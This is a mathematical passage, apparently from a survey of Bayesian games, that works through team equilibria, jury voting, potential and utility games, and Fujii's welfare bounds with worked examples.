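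An example with round numbers shows how this works. Two colleagues choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$, and both receive

$$-a_1^2 - a_2^2 + a_1 a_2 + 2\theta(a_1 + a_2),$$

where $\theta$ measures how useful effort is today. Nobody observes $\theta$, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each colleague sees a private signal equal to $\theta$ plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. Someone whose signal is $y$ expects $\theta$ to be $y/2$, and expects the other person's signal to be $y/2$ too. Suppose that the other person's effort is $b$ times their signal. Setting the slope of one's own expected payoff to zero gives a best effort of $(b/4 + 1/2)\,y$. In equilibrium both use the same multiple, so $b = b/4 + 1/2$, which gives $b = 2/3$.

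The team's problem gives the same number. If both colleagues multiply their signals by $b$, the expected payoff is $4b - 3b^2$, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at $b = 2/3$. Ui uses a theorem of Radner's to show that with quadratic payoffs and normal signals like these, the equilibrium is unique and linear in the signals, so no more complicated plan would do better.

### When all members must use the same plan

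The best profile may require team members to play different roles. Suppose two volunteers cannot talk and succeed only if they turn up for different tasks. They do best if one always takes the kitchen and the other the garden. If nothing tells them who should do which, it is more natural to ask for the best single plan for both to follow. When each picks the kitchen with probability $q$, they succeed with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. It is an equilibrium for both to choose by tossing a fair coin.

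The economist Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that this holds for any team whose $n$ members are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same actions and possible types, and swapping two members changes neither the prior nor the payoffs. Let $\sigma$ be the plan, randomised if necessary, that gives the highest common payoff $U^*$ when all members use it. Then everyone using $\sigma$ is an equilibrium.

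The proof for the best profile overall does not work here. If one member deviates, the result is no longer a symmetric profile, so it could be better than $\sigma$ without contradicting the choice of $\sigma$. McLennan's theorem needs an argument in which everyone deviates a little. Suppose that one member could raise the common payoff by $d > 0$ by switching from $\sigma$ to another plan $\tau$. Now let every member independently use $\tau$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ otherwise, which is again a symmetric profile. The probability that exactly one member uses $\tau$ is $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$, and in that event the team gains $d$. The probability that two or more use it is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)\varepsilon^2$. If $M$ is the most that the team could lose in that event, the common payoff changes by at least

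$$n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\, d \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)\varepsilon^2 M.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the first term is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the second to $\varepsilon^2$, so the total is positive. This symmetric profile would then be better than the best symmetric profile, which is a contradiction, so no member can gain by switching.

The argument depends on randomisation. If the two volunteers could not randomise, the only symmetric profiles would send both to the same task, and neither profile would be an equilibrium. The theorem also allows that asymmetric profiles can be better. If one volunteer at the coin-tossing equilibrium leaned slightly towards the kitchen, the other would do better by choosing the garden every time.

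### Three jurors and a unanimous verdict

A jury example illustrates the small-deviation argument. A defendant is guilty with probability 1/2. Each of three jurors independently forms an impression, "guilty" or "innocent", which is right with probability 0.7. They vote without discussion, and the court convicts only if all three vote to convict. Each juror gets 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

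Suppose first that everybody votes according to their own impression, which is called sincere voting. A guilty defendant is convicted only if all three impressions are right, which has probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$. An innocent defendant is acquitted unless all three are wrong, so the probability of acquittal is $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$. On average the verdict is right 65.8% of the time.

Sincere voting is not an equilibrium. The vote of a juror with an "innocent" impression changes the verdict only if both of the others vote to convict, which under sincere voting means that both have "guilty" impressions. With two impressions of guilt and one of innocence, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.7, so the juror should vote to convict. If one juror always voted to convict and the others stayed sincere, the verdict would be right 70% of the time, a gain of 4.2 percentage points over sincere voting.

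All three jurors cannot make this change at once, since the court would then convict everyone and be right half the time. But each could make it with a small probability. Suppose that a juror with an "innocent" impression votes to convict with probability $x$, and that a juror with a "guilty" impression always does. A juror then votes to convict with probability $0.7 + 0.3x$ if the defendant is guilty and $0.3 + 0.7x$ if not, and the verdict is right with probability

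$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.7 + 0.3x)^3 + 1 - (0.3 + 0.7x)^3\right].$$

At $x = 0.1$ this is 66.9%. The gain over sincere voting is 1.1 points, a little less than the $3 \times 0.1 \times 4.2 = 1.26$ points that McLennan's leading term suggests, because sometimes two or three jurors switch together. The probability is highest when

$$0.3\,(0.7 + 0.3x)^2 = 0.7\,(0.3 + 0.7x)^2,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.314$ and a correct verdict 68.0% of the time.

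The same equation shows that this plan is an equilibrium. For a juror with an "innocent" impression, the left side is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the other two jurors vote to convict. The right side is the probability that the defendant is innocent and the other two vote to convict. Since these are equal, the juror is indifferent between the two votes, so convicting 31.4% of the time is a best response. For a juror with a "guilty" impression, the weights 0.3 and 0.7 swap, and voting to convict is better.

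| How the jurors vote | Right if guilty | Right if innocent | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincerely | 34.3% | 97.3% | 65.8% |
| Best symmetric plan | 50.1% | 85.9% | 68.0% |
| One always convicts, two sincerely | 49.0% | 91.0% | 70.0% |
| All know all three impressions | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

The third row is also an equilibrium, and checking the remaining combinations of plans shows that none does better than 70%. The last row is the full-information optimum, in which the jurors follow the majority of the three impressions.

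Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the two impressions with a continuous range of signals. In their version of this jury, a signal is a number between 0 and 2, and numbers below 1 indicate innocence. Jurors vote to convict when the signal is above a cutoff, without randomising. With this jury's numbers, the cutoff is about 0.686, so the 31.4% of "innocent" signals that lie between 0.686 and 1 lead to a vote to convict.

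Duggan and Martinelli also proved that when higher signals are always strictly stronger evidence of guilt, there is only one symmetric equilibrium in which votes depend on signals. McLennan's theorem implies that this equilibrium is the best symmetric profile. They also showed that as a jury grows, the probability of a mistake tends to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity. Since no symmetric profile does better than the equilibrium, the failure of unanimity comes from the voting rule and not from strategic voting.

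### Potential games

Players often have different payoffs but incentives that a single function can describe. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called an ordinary game of this sort a potential game. According to Ui, van Heumen and others extended the definition to Bayesian games in 1996. A Bayesian potential is a function $v(a; t)$ such that, for every player $i$, every combination of types and all actions,

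$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}; t) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i}; t) = v(a_i, a_{-i}; t) - v(b_i, a_{-i}; t).$$

When one player changes their action, the potential changes by exactly the same amount as that player's payoff. It need not reflect the effect on the other players' payoffs.

The condition is a linear equation, so it still holds after averaging over $t$. Let $V(s) = \sum_t p(t)\, v(s(t); t)$ be the expected potential. If player $i$ changes from plan $s_i$ to $s'_i$, the change in $U_i$ is the average of the changes in $u_i$, which equals the change in $V$. So $V$ is a potential for the strategic form. If a profile of plans maximises $V$, no one can raise their payoff by changing their own plan, because that would also raise $V$. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the strategic form, and so a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. It follows that every finite Bayesian potential game has an equilibrium in which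 nobody randomises, unlike the game in which one person wants the flags to match and the other wants them to differ.

The equilibria are the same as those of a team whose common payoff is $v$. Ui uses this to apply Radner's theorems to players with different goals. The theorems still apply if a player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number that depends on the player's own type, because this does not change which action is best for any type. The resulting game has the same equilibria, though it need not have an exact potential.

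The partners with private costs are a potential game. Ui considers a simple model of a firm with $n$ members who share its value $v(a)$ equally, where member $i$ pays a private cost $c_i(a_i)$. The potential is

$$\frac{v(a)}{n} - \sum_i c_i(a_i),$$

while welfare is $v(a) - \sum_i c_i(a_i)$. The potential counts the costs in full but only one share of the value, because a member who considers working harder bears the whole cost and receives $1/n$ of the benefit. For the two partners, working only when the cost is 1 gives an expected potential of 1, and always working gives 0. The potential therefore points to the plan with welfare 3 and away from the plan with welfare 4.

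In general, a potential leaves out every effect that a player's action has only on others. These effects can be large, as in the example of the two colleagues. Player 1's payoff contains the terms $-a_2^2 + 2\theta a_2$, which depend on player 2's effort but not on player 1's own. We can replace them with $-2a_2^2$, so that player 2's effort harms player 1, and change player 2's payoff in the same way. The old common payoff is a potential for the new game, so the equilibrium is still for each player to multiply their signal by 2/3. Total welfare in this equilibrium is now about −1.78, compared with 0 if both players chose zero effort and 0.4 under the best strategies, which multiply the signals by 1/5.

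Better information lowers welfare in this example. If both colleagues knew $\theta$ exactly, each would choose an effort of $2\theta$ and total welfare would be −8. In a team, better information cannot lower the welfare of the best profile, because the members can always ignore it. For a family of such games, Ui gives conditions on the payoffs under which shared, exact knowledge of $\theta$ yields the highest welfare of any information structure, and opposite conditions under which it yields the lowest.

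### Games in which players receive their marginal contribution

For the strong result it is enough that welfare itself be a potential. Adrian Vetta defined a class of ordinary games with this property in 2002, the basic utility games, and Fujii extended them to private information. Welfare in these games is a function $f$ of the set of actions that the players take. It has to be monotone, which means that adding an action never lowers it, and submodular, which means that an action adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one:

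$$f(X \cup \{u\}) - f(X) \ \ge\ f(Y \cup \{u\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } u \notin Y.$$

A second volunteer in the same kitchen, for example, adds less to welfare than the first. The players' payoffs cannot add up to more than welfare, but they can add up to less, since part of the value may go to outsiders, such as the people the volunteers feed. Each player receives exactly their marginal contribution, which is the amount by which welfare would fall if that player did nothing. In the larger class of valid utility games, a player may also receive more than that.

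If player $i$ changes their action, the second part of the marginal contribution, welfare without player $i$, stays the same, so the player's payoff changes by the same amount as welfare. Welfare is therefore a potential, and the action profile that maximises it is an equilibrium.

To extend this to private information, Fujii treats the same action by different types as different actions. A single function $f$ can then describe welfare for all combinations of types. He proves that the strategic form of a Bayesian basic utility game is again a basic utility game, in which the "actions" are whole plans. The proof constructs a new welfare function $f'$ on sets of plans. Given a combination of types $t$, each plan names one action, so a set $X$ of plans gives a set $X_t$ of actions. Define

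$$f'(X) = \sum_t p(t)\, f(X_t).$$

A set that contains one plan for each player has the value $W(s)$. The set $X$ may also contain several plans for the same player. No player could follow them all at once, but the definition of submodularity covers these sets too.

We now check the conditions. If $X \subseteq Y$, then $X_t \subseteq Y_t$ for every $t$, so $f'$ is monotone because $f$ is. For submodularity, suppose we add the same plan to $X$ and $Y$. If the action it names is not yet in $Y_t$, the action adds at least as much value to $X_t$ as to $Y_t$, because $f$ is submodular. If another plan has already put the action in $Y_t$, adding it again leaves the value of $Y_t$ unchanged and, because $f$ is monotone, cannot lower the value of $X_t$. The inequality holds for every combination of types, so it holds on average. The conditions on payoffs are a linear inequality and a linear equation,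 so they also hold on average.

By Vetta's result, the best strategy profile is then an equilibrium of the strategic form, and by Harsanyi's theorem it is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The price of stability in these games is therefore at least the strategy representability gap, and since it can never be higher, the two are equal. This conclusion depends only on the rule about marginal contributions. Monotonicity and submodularity matter for the question of how far the best profile falls short of the full-information optimum.

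Suppose that a kitchen and a garden each need one volunteer, and that filling these needs is worth 3 and 2 respectively. There are two volunteers. Each can garden with probability 1/2, independently, and can otherwise work only in the kitchen. Each knows only their own abilities, and gets satisfaction equal to the value of any task that would not get done without them. If both garden whenever they can, expected welfare is 3.75. A volunteer who can garden then expects 2 × 1/2 = 1 from the garden and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 from the kitchen, because the other volunteer is equally likely to be in either place. Switching to the kitchen gains the volunteer 0.5 in the half of cases where they have a choice, or 0.25 on average, and raises expected welfare by the same 0.25, to 4. No profile does better than this one, in which one volunteer always works in the kitchen and the other gardens when able. With full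 information, expected welfare would be 4.5.

The equality in the payoff rule is essential. Suppose instead that both volunteers can do either task, that the garden is worth only 1, and that volunteers at the same task share its value equally. This is a valid utility game but not a basic one, because a second volunteer in the kitchen receives half of its value of 3 and adds nothing to welfare. Both go to the kitchen, since 1.5 is more than 1, and welfare is 3 instead of 4. Fujii notes that welfare in the best equilibrium of a valid utility game can fall to half of the optimum, even without private information.

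### How hard it is to find the best profile

These proofs show that the best strategy profile is an equilibrium, but they do not give a quick way to find it. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that finding the best profile is NP-hard even for a team of two members who each choose between two actions and whose cost is always 0 or 1. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it, one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, would give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist. In a team the best equilibrium is the best profile, so finding the best equilibrium is just as hard.

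The difficulty already appears in a problem that resembles a jury of two. Two sensors each make an observation and send a yes or no to a centre, which accepts a hypothesis only if both say yes. The aim is to minimise the probability of error. If the observations are independent given the truth, each sensor should say yes when its evidence passes a threshold. With 20 possible observations per sensor, each has 21 threshold rules, so one can check all 441 pairs. Without this independence, thresholds may not be optimal, and there are $2^{40}$ pairs of plans, about 1.1 trillion. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-complete, even if the two observations together always reveal the truth. In that case the optimum under full information is obvious, so the difficulty lies in finding the best use of private information.

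With two members and two actions each, one can quickly tell whether some pair of plans always succeeds. In the flag example, one can fix one person's flag after "quiet" and follow the consequences around the square until they contradict each other. If one of the two members has three actions, or if there are three members with two actions each, the same question is NP-complete. Teams with Radner's concave payoffs are easier, since any profile that satisfies the equilibrium conditions is optimal.

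Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. Checking one type at a time quickly shows whether a profile is an equilibrium, and members who take turns improving their own plans will eventually reach one, because each improvement raises the common payoff. But there is no simple test of whether that equilibrium is the best. A group of doctors who all recommend treatment 0, for example, would pass every check for equilibrium. Tsitsiklis and Athans accept that their result concerns the worst case and that typical problems may be easier.

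Problems that unfold over time are no easier. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a small control problem in which a second decision-maker sees only a blurred result of the first one's action. Attempts to solve it by computer failed, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, explained why by proving that a discrete version is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves a stronger result for teams that act repeatedly in a changing environment. Without relying on any unproved assumption, it shows that no algorithm can find the best plans in polynomial time in every case, even with two members and a fixed number of rounds.

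## Proved bounds on the best equilibrium when types stay private

Even when the best strategy profile is an equilibrium, its welfare may fall short of the full-information optimum, because players cannot condition their actions on types they do not see. The strategy representability gap, which is 3/4 in the flag example, compares these two levels of welfare.

Alon, Emek and colleagues had earlier made the same comparison in *Bayesian Ignorance* (2010) for games in which players try to minimize costs. In these games, the best strategy profile costs at least as much as the full-information optimum, so the ratio is at least 1, and a larger ratio means a greater loss.

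Without some condition on welfare, the ratio of the best equilibrium welfare with private types to the best welfare with full information can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose two people each draw a random number from 1 to 100 and must guess the other's number, with each correct guess worth 1. With full information they would score 2. With private numbers, each guess is right with probability 1/100 whatever their plan, so their expected total is 0.02.

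### Welfare that counts what the players cover

Fujii's bounds apply when welfare is monotone and submodular, meaning that an action never lowers welfare and adds no more to a set of actions than to a smaller set contained in it. The standard example is coverage, where each action covers certain items and welfare is the total value of the items that at least one player covers. Suppose one volunteer delivers leaflets on Ash Street and Birch Street, another on Birch Street and Cedar Street, and each street is worth 1. Either volunteer alone would achieve 2, but together they achieve 3 because Birch Street counts only once.

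The bounds also require a single welfare function for all combinations of types. A volunteer's type may determine which routes that volunteer can walk, but a route has to cover the same streets whatever the other volunteers' types are. The number-guessing game violates this condition, because the answer "37" is worth 1 or nothing depending on the other person's number. Fujii has a version with $n$ players in which the gap is of order $1/n$. In it, $a$ and $b$ are random secret numbers from 0 to $n-1$, and player $i$ learns only the remainder of $ai + b$ after division by $n$. Welfare is the number of players who name $a$. Players 1 and 2 together could find $a$ by subtracting player 1's remainder from player 2's modulo $n$, but one remainder alone gives no information about $a$.

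### Independent types

For monotone submodular welfare and independent types, Fujii proved that the gap is at least $1 - 1/e$, about 0.632. The proof fixes an optimal combination of actions for every combination of types, then constructs a strategy profile in which the players imitate this full-information optimum. Each player learns their own type, draws imaginary types for everyone else from the common prior, looks up the optimal actions for that combination, and plays their own part.

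Each player then takes every action exactly as often as in the optimum. But the players draw separately, so two may cover the same item while nobody covers another.

For coverage welfare, we can bound this loss one item at a time. Let $q$ be the probability that the optimum covers a given item, and let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ covers it. The optimum covers the item only if at least one player does, so $q \le \sum_i p_i$. Imitating players cover it with the same probabilities $p_i$, but independently of one another. The probability that at least one of them does so is

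$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) \ \ge\ 1 - e^{-\sum_i p_i} \ \ge\ 1 - e^{-q} \ \ge\ \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) q.$$

The first inequality holds because $1 - x \le e^{-x}$. The last holds because the curve $1 - e^{-q}$ is concave and meets the line $(1 - 1/e)\,q$ at $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, so it lies above the line in between. Multiplying by each item's value and summing over items gives the welfare bound. Imitation involves random choices, but some deterministic profile does at least as well.

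For submodular functions that do not split into items, Fujii uses a theorem that Jan Vondrák proved in 2007. Under this theorem, replacing any random set of actions with one that includes each action independently, with the same probability as before, preserves at least a share $1 - 1/e$ of the expected value of a monotone submodular function. Imitating players do at least as well as this independent set, because each takes exactly one action, whereas the independent set may contain several actions of one player and none of another.

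The loss is often much smaller. In the earlier example, two volunteers can each garden with probability 1/2, and the kitchen is worth 3 and the garden 2. With full information, expected welfare is 4.5. If the optimum sends the first volunteer to the garden whenever both are able, the first volunteer imitates it by gardening whenever able. The second, when able, gardens only if the imaginary first volunteer cannot, which happens half the time. Somebody then gardens with probability 5/8, and somebody works in the kitchen with probability 7/8, so expected welfare is 2 × 5/8 + 3 × 7/8 = 3.875. That is 86% of the full-information optimum and slightly below the 4 that the best profile achieves.

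Still, the constant $1 - 1/e$ is the best possible, because Fujii also found games that come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose there are 1,000 volunteers and 1,000 tasks, each worth 1. Every volunteer can do any given task with probability $2 \ln(1000)/1000$, about 1.4%, so each has a private list of about 14 feasible tasks. By a known theorem about random graphs, a coordinator who saw all the lists could almost certainly get all 1,000 tasks done by giving each volunteer a different one.

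The volunteers cannot achieve this by agreeing, for example, that volunteer 7 takes task 7, because that task is on volunteer 7's list only 1.4% of the time. Any plan therefore spreads a volunteer's choices over many tasks. If all the choices are evenly spread, no one takes a given task with probability $(1 - 1/1000)^{1000}$, about 0.368. Uneven plans hardly help, because by Fujii's formula the volunteers complete at most about 637 tasks on average. As the numbers of volunteers and tasks grow, the share of tasks completed under the best plans tends to $1 - 1/e$.

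### Correlated types

The proof by imitation fails if the types are correlated, because players with similar information may make the same choice. Fujii showed with an example how much this can reduce welfare. Each of 100 players receives a list of ten numbers between 1 and 100. In one of the ten positions, chosen at random, every player has a different number. In each of the other nine, all players have the same number. Each player submits one number from their list along with its position, and welfare is the number of different position-number pairs submitted.

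If the players knew the special position, they would all submit their entry from it, and welfare would be 100. But each player's list looks like ten random numbers, so players cannot tell which position is special, and under any strategy each chooses it with probability 1/10. On average, ten players choose it and contribute ten entries. The other nine positions contribute at most one entry each, because everyone has the same number there. Expected welfare is therefore at most 19, and players who choose a position at random almost reach this bound. The gap, measured as the ratio of the two welfare values, is about 0.19.

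With $n$ players and $\sqrt{n}$ positions, the same count gives a welfare of at most $2\sqrt{n}$, while the optimum is $n$, so the ratio is at most $2/\sqrt{n}$. Fujii proved that the ratio is at least about $0.28/\sqrt{n}$ for any monotone submodular welfare function and any common prior, so it can't get much worse than this.

The proof of this lower bound separates the actions that the optimum often assigns to a type from those it rarely assigns. For any type, at most $\sqrt{n}$ actions can have probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ or more, since the probabilities add up to 1. The proof numbers these frequent actions for each type. If every player takes, say, frequent action number 3 for their type, they follow a strategy profile, so their welfare is at most that of the best profile. There are at most $\sqrt{n}$ such profiles, and by submodularity the frequent actions together contribute at most the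 sum of these profiles' welfare, which is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times that of the best profile. A longer argument, in which players choose the rare actions at random, shows that those actions contribute at most about $2.58\sqrt{n}$ times the welfare of the best profile. The full-information optimum is therefore at most about $3.58\sqrt{n}$ times the welfare of the best profile.

Correlation can cause even greater losses when the aim is to save costs. Alon and colleagues use an example from finite geometry whose smallest convenient version has nine villages and twelve bus routes. Each route serves three villages, and any two villages have exactly one route in common, so every village is on four routes. Running a route costs 1, which its passengers share equally. One route is chosen at random. Three travellers each need to reach a different village on it, and a fourth needs that particular route.

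With full information, all four would take the same bus, at a total cost of 1. But a traveller who knows only their own village can choose among four routes, and has a 1/4 chance of picking the right one. Two travellers who pick wrongly never share a bus, since the only route that their villages share is the right one. The expected cost is therefore 1 + 3 × 3/4 = 3.25 under every plan in which nobody books more than one route. In larger versions, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of travellers. In such cost-sharing games it can never exceed that number, because everyone can buy the cheapest connection to their own destination, and none of these connections costs more than the full-information optimum.

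### From the best profile to the best equilibrium

In basic utility games, where welfare is a potential, the price of stability equals the strategy representability gap, so bounds on the gap also apply to the best equilibrium. Suppose each of the 1,000 volunteers gets 1 for doing a task that nobody else does, and 0 otherwise. Then some equilibrium is as good as the best strategy profile, but it still leaves more than a third of the tasks undone.

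A weaker result holds when the potential is only close to the social cost, the sum of the players' costs. Syrgkanis (2015), in *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information*, considered games with independent types and a potential $\Phi$ that satisfies

$$\lambda\, C(a) \ \le\ \Phi(a) \ \le\ \mu\, C(a)$$

for all actions, where $C$ is the social cost. Let $K(s)$ and $\Psi(s)$ be the expected cost and the expected potential of a strategy profile. Let $s^*$ be the profile that minimises $\Psi$, which is an equilibrium, and let $\hat{s}$ be the one that minimises $K$. Then

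$$K(s^*) \ \le\ \frac{\Psi(s^*)}{\lambda} \ \le\ \frac{\Psi(\hat{s})}{\lambda} \ \le\ \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\, K(\hat{s}).$$

The middle step holds because $s^*$ has the lowest expected potential. The equilibrium $s^*$ thus costs at most $\mu/\lambda$ times as much as the best profile. Dividing by the full-information optimum bounds the price of stability by $\mu/\lambda$ times the cost version of the gap, which Syrgkanis calls the information gap.

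In networks whose users share the cost of each link equally, a link that costs $c$ and has $k$ users contributes $c$ to the social cost and $c\,(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k)$ to the potential. The factor $\mu/\lambda$ is therefore about 5.2 with 100 players, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of players. Syrgkanis proved that the information gap stays below a fixed constant in several such games. In one, all players travel to the same destination from independently drawn starting points. In another, the network is undirected, and each player's start and destination are drawn independently from the same distribution. The bus example doesn't contradict these results, because its travellers' destinations are correlated.

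Even players who know all the types may not reach the full-information optimum if they act in their own interest. Alon and colleagues constructed a network game in which every equilibrium with private types costs about the same as the optimum, while even the best equilibrium among fully informed players costs more by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of players.

The best equilibrium can fall short of the optimum even when the strategy representability gap is 1. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and welfare is the winner's value for the item. If everybody bid their true value, the item would always go to the person who valued it most, so the gap is 1. But bidders have no reason to do this, because they would gain nothing by winning. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that with independent values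 the best equilibrium achieves at least $1 - 1/e^2$ of the optimum, about 0.865, and that some auctions come arbitrarily close to this bound. With correlated values the bound is $1 - 1/e$.

The auctions with the least efficient equilibria known before Jin and Lu's work also had fully efficient equilibria, so they were not evidence that the best equilibrium could be inefficient. Jin and Lu altered these auctions slightly so that only the inefficient equilibrium remained in each.

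### A mediator who does not know the types

A mediator, an outside party who privately recommends actions, can make new equilibria possible. Robert Aumann described this idea for ordinary games in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, gives the example of traffic lights, which signal drivers in one direction to go and drivers in the other to stop.

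Suppose that two drivers meet at a crossing. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. The best equilibrium without a mediator is for each to yield with probability 2/3, and its total welfare is about 9.3. Now let a mediator choose at random among the three combinations in which at least one driver yields, and tell each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from going. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 from going instead of 6 from yielding. Both drivers therefore obey, and total welfare is 10, which is more than in the best equilibrium without a mediator but less than the 12 they would get if both always yielded.

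In a Bayesian game, a mediator who does not know the types can draw a strategy for each player. Expected welfare is then an average over the strategy profiles the mediator might draw, so it cannot exceed the welfare of the best profile. In a basic utility game, the best profile is an equilibrium, so such a mediator cannot improve on the best equilibrium.

Harsanyi's equivalence does not carry over to these mediated equilibria. The strategic form and the type-agent form have the same Nash equilibria but different correlated equilibria. In the strategic form, a player sees the recommended action for each of their possible types, and may learn something about the other players' plans from the recommendations for types they do not have. In the type-agent form, each type sees only its own recommended action. The extra information gives players more ways to profit from disobeying, so every correlated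 equilibrium of the strategic form is also one of the type-agent form, but not the other way round. The same limit on welfare applies to both forms, because in both the mediator draws plans without knowing the types.

### A mediator who knows the types

A mediator who knows the types can recommend combinations of actions that no draw of plans could produce. In the flag example, the mediator tosses a coin to choose "raise" or "lower" for the first person, then gives the second person the same recommendation, or the opposite one if both heard "alarm". The pair always wins by following these recommendations, so they form an equilibrium with welfare 1. Each person's recommendation is a fair coin toss whatever the signals, so neither person learns anything from it about what the other heard. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2016), in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete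 Information*, call such recommendations belief-invariant and suggest using them where players want to hide their information from one another, for example to protect trade secrets. Players who share entangled particles can achieve part of the same gain without a mediator who knows the signals.

A Bayesian solution is an equilibrium with a mediator who knows the types. Fujii proved that in any basic utility game, some Bayesian solution reaches the full-information optimum. For any fixed combination of types, the welfare-maximising actions are an equilibrium of the game in which everybody knows the types. The mediator can recommend these actions. Each player would want to follow the recommendation even if they knew everyone's type, so they also want to follow it when they know less and have to average over the possibilities. For the volunteers in the kitchen and garden, the mediator raises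 expected welfare from 4 to 4.5.

The same argument works for first-price auctions. If everybody knows the values and ties go to the bidder who values the item most, the two bidders with the highest values can both bid the second-highest value in equilibrium. A mediator who knows the values can recommend these bids, and the price of stability rises to 1, as Jin and Lu also found.

But knowing the types does not help when the best actions are not an equilibrium even among informed players. The two business partners, who each receive half of what their work produces, would still refuse to work at a cost of 3, whatever a mediator recommended.

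### A mediator who has to ask

Most mediators have to rely on what the players tell them. In a communication equilibrium, the players report their types privately, the mediator recommends actions, and nobody can gain by lying, disobeying, or doing both. In the flag example, relying on reports does not reduce welfare, because both people want to win and have no reason to lie.

It also causes no loss for the volunteers in the kitchen and garden, although their payoffs differ. Suppose that the mediator asks both whether they can garden, sends one of them there if possible, and tosses a coin if both can. A volunteer who can garden expects 2.25 from saying so, but only 1.5 from denying it and then choosing the better of the two places. A volunteer who cannot garden expects 1.5 from honesty and 0.75 from pretending. Nobody gains by disobeying after an honest report either, so expected welfare is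 4.5.

Fujii gives an example in which asking fails. Cooking is worth 2, gardening is worth 1, and changing a light bulb is worth a small amount $\varepsilon$. With probability 1/2 the first volunteer can only change the bulb, and otherwise they can only cook. The second volunteer can either cook and change the bulb, or work in the garden. Each volunteer receives their marginal contribution.

With full information, the second volunteer would go to the kitchen if the first could only change the bulb, for a welfare of $2 + \varepsilon$. If the first could cook, the second would garden, for a welfare of 3. The average is $(5 + \varepsilon)/2$.

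A mediator who has to ask the first volunteer which task they can do cannot achieve this. The first volunteer always wants the second to garden, because the first then receives $\varepsilon$ for the bulb or 2 for cooking, and nothing if the second goes to the kitchen. Whichever task they can do, the first volunteer will make the report that is more likely to send the second to the garden. They will therefore report honestly only if both reports lead to the second gardening with the same probability.

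But then the second volunteer learns nothing about the first from a recommendation to garden. The second expects $(2 + \varepsilon)/2$ from going to the kitchen, since their cooking counts half of the time and their work on the bulb the other half. Gardening gives only 1, so they would disobey any advice to garden. In the only communication equilibrium, the second volunteer always goes to the kitchen, and welfare is $2 + \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the ratio of this welfare to the full-information optimum tends to 4/5.

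The example works only because the light bulb is worth something, however little. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, a volunteer who could only change the bulb would gain nothing by lying. The mediator could then send the second volunteer to the right place every time, and welfare would be 2.5.

| Highest welfare in equilibrium | No mediator, or one who only draws plans | Mediator who asks for types | Mediator who knows types |
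|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen and garden | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Light bulb, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.55 |

Fujii did not determine how low the price of stability can fall in basic utility games when the mediator must ask players for their types. With independent types, the lowest possible value is at most 4/5, by the light-bulb example, and at least $1 - 1/e$, because a mediator can always ignore the reports and recommend the best Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

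## Proved bounds on the worst equilibrium

In the flag example, the equilibrium in which both people toss a fair coin is worth 1/2, because a single coin makes the flags match half of the time, whatever the other person does. No equilibrium is worth less, because if a pair won less than half of the time, either person could raise the probability of winning to 1/2 by tossing a coin instead. The full-information optimum is 1, so the price of anarchy is 1/2. The proof does not use the signal probabilities, so the result holds for any common prior.

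Most bounds on bad equilibria are proved by picking a deviation for each player and adding up what the deviations would earn. In an equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, so the players together must earn at least that much.

### Smoothness

In the usual version of the argument, each player deviates to their part in an optimal outcome. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls an ordinary game $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if every two combinations of actions $a$ and $a^*$ satisfy

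$$\sum_i u_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \ \ge\ \lambda\, W(a^*) - \mu\, W(a).$$

Each term on the left is one player's payoff after switching to $a^*_i$ while everyone else stays at $a$. The inequality holds with a large $\lambda$ and a small $\mu$ if the other players' actions cannot greatly reduce these payoffs.

Now let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ an optimal outcome, and suppose that payoffs never add up to more than welfare. Then

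$$W(a) \ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(a) \ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \ \ge\ \lambda\, W(a^*) - \mu\, W(a).$$

The second step holds because $a$ is an equilibrium, and the third is smoothness. Moving $\mu W(a)$ to the left gives

$$W(a) \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\, W(a^*).$$

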